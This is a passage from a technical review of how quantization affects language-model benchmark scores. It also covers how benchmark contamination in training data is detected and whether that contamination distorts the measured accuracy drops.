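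Lee and colleagues conclude that quantized models struggle with instruction following and hallucination detection. Part of their evidence is a comparison of Llama 2 13B at 4 bits with Llama 2 7B at 16 bits. On IFEval, the 13B model led the 7B model by 37.5 to 35.3 before quantization but fell behind after it, scoring 33.3 and 33.4. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions that they use to measure hallucination, the 7B model already led by 45.3 to 44.0 when both models were at 16 bits, so quantization didn't cause the 13B model to trail. In most of their other Llama comparisons, 4-bit weights lowered TruthfulQA scores by between 0 and 3.6 points.

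Larger quantized models usually beat smaller full-precision ones. Llama 3.2 3B with 4-bit GPTQ takes up 1.5 gigabytes and averaged 59.6 on six older tests, while the 16-bit 1B model takes up 2 gigabytes and averaged 47.8. The 3B model also scored higher on IFEval, by 52.8 to 41.6. The 405B model with 4-bit GPTQ beat the 16-bit 70B model on the older tests, by 81.8 to 78.8, but lost to it on IFEval, by 72.9 to 75.5. Even at 4 bits, the 405B model needs more memory than the 16-bit 70B model.

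### High recovery on broader suites

Kurtić and colleagues also tested newer tasks and found much smaller losses. They quantized the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters to FP8, to 8-bit integers (INT8) and to 4-bit weights. Besides the two sets of tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, they ran HumanEval and HumanEval+ (writing programs), RULER (inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens) and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges answers to 500 difficult prompts. The 8B model had these recoveries, in percent:

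| Test | FP8 | INT8 | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| WinoGrande | 99.5 | 100.5 | 99.9 |
| IFEval | 99.1 | 100.1 | 98.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 101.3 | 100.3 | 93.6 |
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 101.0 | 98.8 | 97.4 |
| RULER | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 103.9 | 105.4 | 93.0 |

The 8-bit versions show no clear loss on any type of task. With 4-bit weights, recovery is above 99% on HellaSwag and WinoGrande but between 93% and 98% on most of the harder tests. Critics of the older tests would expect this pattern, though the losses are small. The Arena-Hard loss is 1.8 points, within the test's margin of error. Larger models lose less, and at 4 bits the 405B model recovers almost 100% on the leaderboard's older tests and 98.9% on its newer ones.

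*We ran over half a million evaluations on quantized LLMs* (2024), an earlier account of this work published by the software company Red Hat, reports that the quantized models show no discernible differences from the originals on average, with 99.9% recovery on coding at 8 bits and 98.9% at 4 bits. This is a vendor's assessment of its own quantized models, and its four authors also wrote the academic paper, so the two aren't independent evidence. Red Hat chose its quantization settings using the older leaderboard tests, which include HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Recovery on those tests may therefore be slightly inflated, and the newer tests are a fairer check.

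Kurtić and colleagues attribute several of the accuracy losses that Lee and colleagues reported to poor settings. Lee and colleagues' 8-bit integer version of the 405B model scored about 10 points below the FP8 version on the newer leaderboard tests, and better tuning reduced that gap to 0.7 points. Quantizing the 405B model to 4 bits also preserved its ability to follow instructions, with an IFEval score of 88.0% against 87.7% for the original.

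Prompting may explain part of the disagreement. For the unquantized Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues report 50.1% on IFEval, while Kurtić and colleagues report 77.8%. Red Hat lists sensitivity to chat prompt format among the likely reasons people had found quantized models disappointing.

Good tuning can thus avoid most of the damage, but people who download a quantized model often don't know how carefully someone tuned it. They need a test that detects bad conversions, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande missed two at 405B.

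### Contest mathematics

Some of the largest reported losses at 4 bits come from mathematics contests. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, mainly study stereotypes and fairness, but they also checked the abilities of their quantized models. They used MMLU and the 2025 AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school students. The results for two reasoning models, in percent, were:

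| Model and test | 16-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, MMLU | 86.0 | 85.3 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME | 51.7 | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 70.4 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | 31.7 | 32.5 | 25.8 |

With GPTQ, the Qwen model lost 1.5 points on MMLU and 13.4 on AIME. Marcuzzi and colleagues had the models write out their answers on both benchmarks, so option scoring can't explain the difference. In contrast, the Llama model with AWQ lost 4.1 points on MMLU and gained slightly on AIME.

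AIME has only 30 problems, and each model answered each one four times, so the 13.4 points are 16 answers out of 120. Of the four 4-bit AIME results in the table, only this one differs significantly from the original. The Qwen model also scored lower with 8-bit AWQ (44.2%) than with 4-bit AWQ, which is hard to explain except as noise. Two other contests, CMIMC and HMMT, bring the total to 400 answers per version. Over all three contests, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 32.8% with AWQ and to 30.3% with GPTQ, so the loss doesn't depend on AIME alone.

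Two other groups tested the same Qwen model on AIME problems and found much smaller losses. One was Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, and the other was Kurtić and colleagues:

| Study | AIME problems | 16-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcuzzi and colleagues | 30 from 2025, four answers each | 51.7% | 38.3% | 46.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 120 from 2022 to 2025 | 55.8% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
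| Kurtić and colleagues | 2024 contest, 20 answers each | 66.7% | 66.0% | – |

GPTQ did worse than AWQ in Marcuzzi and colleagues' test and better in Liu and colleagues'. But for the 32B model in the same family, Liu and colleagues found that AWQ kept the full 61.7% while GPTQ fell to 53.3%. The studies used different problems, software and quantization settings, so no single cause stands out. Still, a 13-point loss on AIME is clearly not typical of 4-bit weights. Kurtić and colleagues found the largest losses in the smallest model they tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and even that model kept 93.5% of its unquantized score across three reasoning tests at 4 bits.

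### Whether harder tasks lose more

Liu and colleagues report that quantization can reduce accuracy up to four times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. When they rounded the weights, activations and stored context of a 32B model trained on another model's solutions to 4 bits, it lost 4.2 points on AIME, 1.4 on MATH-500 and none on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, was more sensitive to quantization. With 3-bit weights, it lost 15 points on AIME, while the other model lost 10.

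Lee and colleagues conclude instead that difficulty doesn't predict the loss, because some hard tasks stayed stable while easier ones fell. Their evidence is weak for tasks that the original model could barely do, because a small drop in points can be a large share of a low score. With 4-bit AWQ, Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.7 points on the hardest MATH problems and 1.1 on HellaSwag. The original model scored only 11.7% on those MATH problems, so quantization removed 14% of its score there, compared with 2% of its chance-corrected score on HellaSwag. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 76 quantized configurations of ten models, subtracts chance scores so that it can compare multiple-choice tests with open-ended ones.

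A hard test is therefore most informative when the original model does well on it. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProQuant*, provide an example with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. They compressed these subnetworks to an average of 2.5 bits with four methods:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 96.4% | 95.4% |
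| MxMoE | 93.9% | 51.8% |
| GEMQ | 93.9% | 45.6% |
| PMQ | 95.5% | 39.8% |
| ProQuant | 95.5% | 93.2% |

GSM8K and MATH-500 both require written solutions, and the original model did almost equally well on them. Under three of the quantization methods, it lost about half of its MATH-500 accuracy but almost none of its GSM8K accuracy. PMQ did better than MxMoE and GEMQ on GSM8K but worse than both on MATH-500. Replacing a multiple-choice test with a generative one may therefore not reveal the damage if the new test is too easy.

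### Long inputs

Mekala and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models on tasks with inputs of more than 64,000 tokens and on tasks that require long answers. Average losses were less than a point at 8 bits. At 4 bits, they were 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with bitsandbytes. Losses grew with input length, reaching an average of 23 points at 128,000 tokens in the worst case.

The averages hide large differences between models. On ONERULER, where a model must find a fact hidden in a long text in one of 26 languages, quantizing with bitsandbytes lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised Qwen 2.5 72B's by 0.6.

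Kurtić and colleagues' RULER results look much better, with about 98% recovery or more throughout. Mekala and colleagues object that averaging over all lengths and tasks may hide losses on the longest inputs. RULER is also in English, and Mekala and colleagues found larger losses in other languages. Kurtić and colleagues didn't test bitsandbytes, which caused the worst failures in the other study. For GPTQ and AWQ, the two studies differ by only a few points on average.

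### The same models on old and new tests

A few studies ran both HellaSwag and generative tasks on the same quantized models, which makes it possible to compare the rankings. These are Lee and colleagues' scores for Llama 3.1 8B, where the two 4-bit GPTQ versions come from different software:

| Version | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 80.21 | 76.16 | 76.65 | 50.09 |
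| SmoothQuant W8A8 | 80.08 | 77.11 | 76.12 | 50.25 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | 80.27 | 77.19 | 75.81 | 50.53 |
| FP8 | 80.12 | 77.43 | 74.75 | 49.16 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 79.10 | 75.37 | 73.39 | 47.97 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit (AutoGPTQ) | 78.36 | 75.22 | 72.33 | 47.95 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit (llmcompressor) | 78.53 | 76.64 | 69.98 | 44.81 |

On all four tests, every 8-bit version scored higher than every 4-bit version. The ranking of the three 4-bit versions varied by test. The llmcompressor version scored highest of them on WinoGrande, half a point above the 16-bit model, but lowest on GSM8K and IFEval.

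Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, found the same order but very different losses. Kurt converted Llama 3.1 8B to 13 llama.cpp formats, including three 3-bit formats that differ slightly in size:

| Format | HellaSwag | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 72.51 | 77.63 | 78.93 | 63.50 |
| 3-bit, large | 73.54 | 74.07 | 79.14 | 62.31 |
| 3-bit, medium | 73.41 | 73.16 | 77.19 | 62.01 |
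| 3-bit, small | 71.87 | 68.31 | 73.89 | 59.31 |

The 3-bit formats rank in order of size on all four tests. But on HellaSwag, two of them scored higher than the original model. The smallest format lost 12% of the original's score on GSM8K and, after correcting for chance, 11% on MMLU, compared with 1% on HellaSwag. MMLU is usually scored on given options too, so the problem seems to lie more with HellaSwag than with option scoring in general.

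Choosing between two good 4-bit methods is harder. Kurtić and colleagues compared GPTQ and AWQ on the 8B and 70B models. AWQ led by 0.2 and 0.4 points on the leaderboard tests, while GPTQ led by 2.9 and 0.8 points on chat and programming. Choosing by leaderboard average would mean picking the method that did worse on the open-ended tasks. For the 8B model, HellaSwag and WinoGrande alone rank the methods in the same order as the open-ended tasks, with GPTQ ahead by 0.3 and 1.2 points. For the 70B model they don't, as AWQ leads on both by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

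## How much of these benchmarks is in training data

Language models train largely on web text, and LAMBADA, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande have been available online for years. A model's training data may therefore include test items, in which case its score may partly reflect memorization. This can inflate the absolute score, but it doesn't necessarily distort the change in accuracy after quantization.

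### Four routes into the training data

A model can read the text that a benchmark came from without ever seeing the benchmark. How much this gives away depends on how the creators used that text:

| Benchmark | Source text | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Novels | The whole passage, including the missing word |
| HellaSwag | WikiHow articles and video captions | The correct ending, but not the wrong ones |
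| PIQA | Instructables pages | The working solution, if the annotator copied it |
| WinoGrande | None, apart from a word taken from a WikiHow article | Nothing |

Complete items with their answers also enter training data, because people post copies of the datasets online and web crawlers collect them. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, can add a benchmark's official training split, such as PIQA's 16,000 training pairs. Paraphrases and translations of items also bring their content into training data. Quantization can also expose a model to benchmark items through calibration data.

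A test still counts as zero-shot in all these cases, but the score means something different in each. A model trained on the novels can answer a LAMBADA item from memory, while training on WikiHow doesn't reveal any WinoGrande answers. If the model was trained on complete test items, the score doesn't show how much is recall. If it was trained on the official training split, it has learned the task from other items, so its score is more like the fine-tuned results in the original benchmark papers. If it was trained on paraphrases or translations of the test items, only their wording is new to it.

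### Searching for overlap

Researchers usually look for contamination by searching the training text for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes an early version of the procedure:

1. Convert the test items and the training text to lowercase and remove the punctuation.
2. Choose n for each benchmark according to the length of its shortest items, but never below 8 or above 13 words. This gave 8 for PIQA and 13 for the other three.
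3. Flag every item that shares at least one n-gram with any training document. The remaining items form the clean subset.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on the clean subset with its accuracy on the full test.

The cutting-board item from earlier has a nine-word goal ("Keep a cutting board from sliding on the counter") and a seven-word correct solution ("Lay a damp cloth under the board"), which together contain nine 8-grams. If a cooking site has the sentence "A towel will keep a cutting board from sliding on the counter", two of the nine match and the procedure flags the item, even though the site has nothing about damp cloths.

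The difference between the full and the clean accuracy is the estimated performance gain. With f as the share of flagged items,

gain = A(all) − A(clean) = f × (A(flagged) − A(clean))

A large gain therefore requires both many flagged items and a much higher accuracy on them. The GPT-3 paper gives these results for the largest model, using prompts with worked examples:

| Benchmark | Flagged | Accuracy, all items | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, clean | Gain in points |
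|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank prompt | 43% | 86.4% | 86.9% | 86.0% | 0.4 |
| LAMBADA, no blanks | 43% | 77.8% | 78.5% | 77.2% | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.5% | 79.3% | 86.2% | 79.2% | 0.1 |
| PIQA | 29% | 82.3% | 89.9% | 79.3% | 3.0 |
| WinoGrande | 0% | 77.7% | – | 77.7% | 0.0 |

OpenAI tried to remove benchmark text before training, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. This probably explains the high overlap for LAMBADA. Much of that overlap was genuine contamination, but it barely affected the score.

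PIQA is harder to interpret. The 10.6-point gap between flagged and clean items is about six standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. OpenAI collected its training data before PIQA's test set was released, but the data included some of the web pages that PIQA's annotators had worked from. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar gap. OpenAI therefore suspected that the items annotators copied from web pages were simply easier, but couldn't prove it, and marked the PIQA results with an asterisk.

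### The Llama 3 figures

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports much larger gains. Its method largely follows *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024). It flags an item if the share of the item's tokens that lie in matching 8-grams exceeds a threshold, rather than flagging it for any match. In the cutting-board example, counting words as tokens, the match covers nine of 16, or 56%. For each benchmark, Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest statistically significant gain.

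| Benchmark | Flagged | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| WinoGrande | 6% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The table in the report has no row for LAMBADA.

The 85% figure for HellaSwag may overstate how much of the benchmark Llama 3 trained on, because an item is flagged when it shares enough eight-token phrases with the training text, even if those phrases come from unrelated documents. Choosing the threshold that gives the largest gain also pushes the estimate upwards. The gains hardly change between 8 and 405 billion parameters, although larger models usually memorize more. As with PIQA in the GPT-3 paper, this could be because the flagged items are easier for every model. It could also be because large models already do well on HellaSwag and PIQA and have less room to benefit from memory.

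Other searches for HellaSwag items gave very different results. *Llama 2* (2023) concluded that contamination had raised scores only on HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) flagged almost the same share of HellaSwag as *Llama 2* had. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found no contaminated items in a sample of 1,000 from HellaSwag.

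| Text searched | Rule for flagging an item | Share of HellaSwag flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training data | Any matching run of 13 words | 1.5% |
| Llama 2's training data | Long matches cover at least 80% of the item, allowing a few mismatched tokens | 8.4% |
| Llama 3's training data | 8-token matches cover a share chosen to maximize the gain | 85% |
| The Pile, DCLM and two web crawls from 2025 | Exact text match | 0% |

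The searches covered different text, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. But a contamination rate means little unless readers know the rule used to calculate it.

### How the detection method changes the estimate

To compare methods on the same data, Singh and colleagues applied four of them to 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from the Llama 1 family and three from the Pythia family. HellaSwag and PIQA were among the benchmarks, but LAMBADA and WinoGrande were not. Each method gives an item a score between 0 and 1:

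- Token-match uses the share of tokens that lie in any matching n-gram.
- Ngram-match uses the share of the item's n-grams that match. The cutting-board item would score 2/9.
- Token-extend lengthens each match as far as possible and can tolerate a few mismatched tokens.
- Longest-match does the same but counts only the longest match, so scattered common phrases don't add up.

They chose the threshold for each model and benchmark by maximizing

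z = gain / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores and N the number of clean items. Dividing by the standard error keeps a very small clean subset from winning by luck.

The results depended heavily on n. For Llama 65B on PIQA, 67.9% of items had some overlap at n = 8, but only 33.8% did at n = 10. The estimated gain never rose much above four points when n was 10 or more, while the best settings gave at least ten points on both PIQA and HellaSwag. Singh and colleagues conclude that earlier reports, including the GPT-3 paper, missed contamination because their rules were too strict. The gains for the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, were roughly two to eight points across benchmarks.

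Longest-match worked best overall, with a significant gain in 54 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark. HellaSwag was the main exception, with an average z of 10.3 for longest-match and 12.6 for token-match. PIQA showed the same pattern more weakly. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the way both benchmarks score the text of each option, so that any familiar phrase in the correct option helps, even if it comes from an unrelated document.

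In the cast-iron pan item, for example, the correct ending includes the phrase "rub a thin film of oil over the surface". If many cooking sites use that phrase, its later words could become more predictable, which would raise the ending's total log-probability. In the earlier example, a rise from −31.0 to −29.0 was enough to make this ending the winner under acc_norm. Familiar phrases in the question don't have this direct effect.

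When Singh and colleagues counted only matches inside the answer, their method more clearly separated the items that benefited. They call the evidence preliminary and doubt that such matches should count as contamination. A model that assigns a higher probability to ordinary cooking instructions than to nonsense has learned something about cooking, or at least about how people write about it. Part of the ten-point gain may therefore be a side effect of scoring endings by probability.

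All these gains are also correlational. An item with common phrases is more likely to match the training text and is probably easier, so clean and flagged items may differ in difficulty. Separating the effect of contamination from that of difficulty requires training models with and without the test items.

### Inserting test items on purpose

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports such an experiment. The researchers pooled questions from seven benchmarks, with over half coming from HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. They inserted some questions at random positions in the training text 4, 12, 36 or 144 times and held back another 10,000. They then scored the models zero-shot by the probabilities assigned to the answer options. The models' advantage on the inserted questions over the held-back ones faded as training continued on other text. *Train Once, Answer All*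 (2025) repeated the experiment and again found substantial forgetting. After further training on five times the compute-optimal amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter, a significant advantage remained only for questions inserted 144 times.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Both models in a pair were trained on the same text, but one also saw inserted material, including items from HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, with between 0 and 256 copies of each item. The inserted material made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Models memorized a text better when its copies made up a larger share of the corpus, and they could forget it if it appeared only early in training. A test item that appears once among trillions of tokens is therefore a much smaller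 concern than one repeated on hundreds of websites or one that appears shortly before training ends.

Exposure to benchmark data late in training can raise scores considerably, but the effect has limits. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of French and English models, describes an 8-billion-parameter model deliberately trained on benchmark test sets in its final stage. Its average score reached that of Qwen2-7B only when benchmark data made up as much as 16% of the training mix, and it still got some of the test items wrong. Its score on CareQA, a healthcare test that was not in the mix, rose from 39.4% to 56.3%, so some of the improvement carried over to other tests, perhaps because the model had practised the question format.

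### Tests with written answers

Contamination works differently when a model must write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, accuracy stayed close to that of the uncontaminated models, but at about 100 copies it jumped sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorized solutions without learning the mathematics.

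A memorized solution is also fragile, because one wrong token can end the recall. With 1,000 copies in training, choosing tokens more randomly (sampling at temperature 1) instead of always taking the most probable one cut accuracy by up to a factor of 40. Longer solutions were also harder to reproduce. Recall is easier on HellaSwag and PIQA, where the right option only needs a slightly higher probability than the others. However, the models tested are tiny by current standards, and larger ones need fewer copies to memorize a text.

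Memorization can help a model even when a question is reworded. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) fine-tuned models on arbitrary facts that determined the correct option in 2,048 four-option database and programming tasks. One copy of each model learned the facts for half the tasks, and another copy learned the rest. Learning the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from a chance level of 25%, and the gains were almost as large after rewording. Unlike a short fact, a memorized chain of reasoning apparently can't help when the question changes.

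### After post-training

The effect of contamination on scores can reappear after it seems to have faded. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued training four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP (short Python problems) into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated versions scored much higher at first, but their advantage was close to zero by the end.

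The researchers then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' official training splits, which contained no test items. This nearly always brought back a gap of more than two points, and the largest was about four. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, the advantage appeared only on the contaminated tests. After reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for correct answers, a smaller advantage also appeared on similar uncontaminated tests. The error bars don't cover variation between training runs, so gaps of two points are uncertain.

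An instruction-tuned model may therefore have been trained on benchmark data even if its base model appears not to have been. Removing exact matches with benchmark prompts from the post-training data, as Meta did for Llama 3, misses paraphrases and can't undo earlier exposure.

### Rewriting the benchmark

If a model may have memorized a test, an obvious remedy is to change the questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 ways of doing this in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, using ten models and five benchmarks, none of which are among the usual four. They first used three detection methods to find models that appeared uncontaminated, then fine-tuned these models on the test questions.

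They used two measures, each equal to 100% minus a flip rate. Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the clean and the contaminated model get the same result. Here are some averages for MMLU under the milder form of contamination:

| Version of MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance |
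|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 88.2% |
| Some words replaced with synonyms | 93.5% | 88.8% |
| Translated into Chinese | 76.1% | 88.0% |
| Six kinds of change combined (MPA) | 68.6% | 90.1% |
| New questions that require analysis | 66.6% | 97.0% |

Edits light enough to keep the test intact did little against memorization, and heavier edits gave more protection but produced a different test. One rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" added that the question was about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning significantly outperformed the unchanged benchmark on all five tests, though some worked well on one. Translation into Chinese raised resistance to memorization from 70.9% to 96.6% on RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places.

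Paraphrase tests are also hard to interpret when the rewording is not faithful to the original. *WinoWhat* found that models score lower on reworded WinoGrande sentences, and that for the Pythia models the gap widens with size. Such a gap can be a sign of memorization, but a search of the Pile, the Pythia models' training corpus, found no WinoGrande items. Other models also did worse on reworded versions of the official test questions, whose answers are not public, so the rewording itself may have made the sentences harder.

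*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) adjusts the score instead of the questions. A developer inserts some test items into the training data a known number of times and uses the model's results on them to estimate how much exposure raises accuracy. The Hubble models can be used to check the correction because each contaminated model has an uncontaminated counterpart. Someone who downloads a finished model can't use this method, since the items have to be inserted before training.

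## Whether contamination cancels out in the comparison

A quantized model and its full-precision baseline come from the same training run. If that run included benchmark items, both versions were exposed to them equally. Any resulting inflation should appear in both scores, and subtracting one from the other should remove it. Marcuzzi and colleagues make this argument in an appendix to their study of bias. They accept that their benchmarks may have leaked into training data, but consider this a limited concern because they study the effect of quantization on each model and don't compare models trained on different text.

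Their supporting evidence is a 2022 study by Xu and Hu on distillation, a different kind of compression that trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The study found that distillation made language models less toxic. Contamination might have explained this, but the reduction also appeared on data the models had not seen in training. Comparing seen and unseen data is the right kind of test, but the study measured toxicity rather than accuracy, and distillation trains new weights, whereas quantization rounds existing ones.

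Both versions start with the same memorized items because they share training data, but rounding might damage memorized answers more or less than other answers.

### The algebra of the drop

Let k be the share of test items that are contaminated. The drop on the whole test, in points, is then

total drop = (1 − k) × clean drop + k × contaminated drop

= clean drop + k × (contaminated drop − clean drop)

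The total equals the clean drop only if both groups of items lose the same number of points. Take an invented test with k = 0.3. Quantization lowers accuracy on the clean items from 60% to 57%, a relative drop of 5%. The baseline gets 90% of the contaminated items right, which gives it 69% on the whole test. The result depends on what happens to that 90%:

| Contaminated items after quantization | Whole test after quantization | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
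|---|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 66.75% | 2.25 points | 3.3% |
| 87% | 66.0% | 3.0 points | 4.3% |
| 85.5% | 65.55% | 3.45 points | 5.0% |
| 80% | 63.9% | 5.1 points | 7.4% |

If accuracy on the contaminated items falls from 90% to 87%, both groups lose three points and the absolute drop is correct. But the relative drop is too small, because it divides the three points by an inflated baseline of 69% instead of 60%. The relative drop is correct only if the contaminated items lose 4.5 points, and then the absolute drop is too large. So whenever contamination raises the baseline and quantization lowers clean accuracy, at least one of the two measures is wrong.

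Chance correction makes the distortion worse. If the invented test had two options per item, the clean items would lose 3 of their 10 points above chance, or 30%. The whole test, with the same 3-point loss, would lose 3 of its 19 points above chance, or 16%.

An inflated baseline matters most in comparisons between models. Two models could be equally sensitive to rounding and still have relative drops of 5.0% and 4.3% because one was trained on some of the test items. Comparing two quantization methods on one model is safer, since both share a baseline. Contamination can reverse their ranking only if one method does better on the clean items and the other on the contaminated ones.

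The error also depends on k, the share of contaminated items. Meta flagged 6% of WinoGrande as contaminated for Llama 3. At that share, the total drop would be 0.6 points too large even if contaminated items lost ten points more than clean ones. For HellaSwag, estimates of contamination range from 0% to 85%, which is too wide to put a useful limit on the error.

### How fast memory has to fade

If memory survived quantization completely, contaminated items would lose fewer points than clean ones. Suppose a model can work out a share a of the answers and remembers a share r of the rest. Its accuracy on contaminated items is

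a + r × (1 − a)

In the invented test, a is 60% and accuracy on contaminated items is 90%, so r must be 75%. Quantization lowers a to 57%. If r stays at 75%, accuracy on contaminated items becomes 57 + 0.75 × 43 = 89.25%. That is a drop of only 0.75 points, compared with 3 points without contamination, because the model still remembers three quarters of the answers it can no longer work out.

The contaminated items would lose three points, like the clean ones, only if r shrank by about 7%, to 70%. If r shrinks by 29%, accuracy on them falls to 80% and contamination exaggerates the damage. The direction of the error therefore depends on how fast memory fades compared with ability. Real models probably don't separate memory from ability so neatly, but by this calculation equal losses would be something of a coincidence.

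Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, derive a similar result for measurement errors in general. They write the measured change as the true change plus the change in the instrument's error. An error can create or reverse a drop only if it changes with precision, though one that works the same way at both precisions can still shrink a drop.

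One of their examples is SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, a test in which models choose between a correct and a hallucinated answer. After quantization to NF4, the bitsandbytes library's 4-bit format, accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they scored each answer by its mean log-probability, but fell by 13.6 points when the model had to pick a letter. In the lettered version the correct answer always came first, and quantization changed how strongly models preferred the first position, which explains part of the gap. The errors didn't cancel even though both results compare the same model before and after quantization on the same items.

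### Facts, contest problems and images

The main reason to expect memorized answers to survive quantization is that rounding mostly changes a model's choice when answers are nearly tied, and a model should prefer a memorized answer by a wide margin. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a pattern that fits this in *Through a Compressed Lens*. They tested how well Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models recalled facts, such as the name of a person's father, before and after quantization. The 8-bit versions stayed close to the originals, while the 4-bit versions lost accuracy. The losses tended to be worse for types of fact that the original model had not fully mastered.

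However, the facts a model knows well probably appeared in its training data many times and in many wordings, whereas a benchmark item may have appeared only once. Well-known facts are also easier, so the pattern could reflect difficulty rather than memory.

Contest mathematics gives a weak hint in the same direction. The 2025 AIME took place in February 2025, shortly after the release of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, so the model can't have trained on that contest. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that the model lost 13.4 points on the contest's problems when quantized with their 4-bit GPTQ. Kurtić and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested it on older or mixed problems and found losses of less than a point. Losses would be smaller on older problems if the model had memorized some of them and that memory survived quantization.

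But the groups' setups also differed, and the losses were much closer with AWQ. Splitting Liu and colleagues' results by year would remove the differences in software and settings but leave only 30 problems from 2025.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of seen and unseen items comes from image classifiers. In *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Fu, Li and Wang (2026) trained two small networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and quantized their weights and activations with six methods. They then measured the gap between accuracy on training images and on test images. An unchanged gap means both sets lost the same number of points, and a smaller gap means the training images lost more.

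| Precision | ResNet-18, 100 classes | MobileNetV2, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 bits | Gap almost unchanged | Gap almost unchanged |
| 4 bits | Little change | Gap much smaller |
| 2 bits | Gap nearly gone with most methods | Gap nearly gone with most methods |

At 6 and 8 bits, the inflation cancels when the change in accuracy is measured in percentage points. At 4 bits, it cancels for one network but not for the other, which loses more accuracy on the images seen in training than on unseen images. The 2-bit results are less informative because two of the methods left some models no better than guessing, with accuracy on the training images falling to about 1% for ResNet-18 and 10% for MobileNetV2.

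These networks were trained to label those exact images, which is much more direct exposure than a language model gets from a test item in a web crawl. Fu and colleagues also found that the shrinking gap only partly explained why training images became harder to tell from other images, and that the change in the models' confidence explained it better. A difference between seen and unseen items might therefore appear in a language model's margins before it appears in its accuracy.

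### Verbatim recall

The strongest evidence that quantization degrades memorization faster than general ability comes from text that models can recite. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) used the Pythia models, for which researchers have published lists of memorized 64-token training passages. Sasi gave the model the first 32 tokens of each passage, had it generate the most probable token at each step, and counted a success only if all of the next 32 tokens matched. Sasi also measured perplexity on text from the Pile to track general ability.

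| Model | Recall, unquantized | Recall, NF4 | Share of recall kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 75.6% | 29.4% | 39% | 41% |
| Pythia 410M | 83.4% | 22.8% | 27% | 73% |
| Pythia 1B | 83.0% | 59.6% | 72% | 4% |

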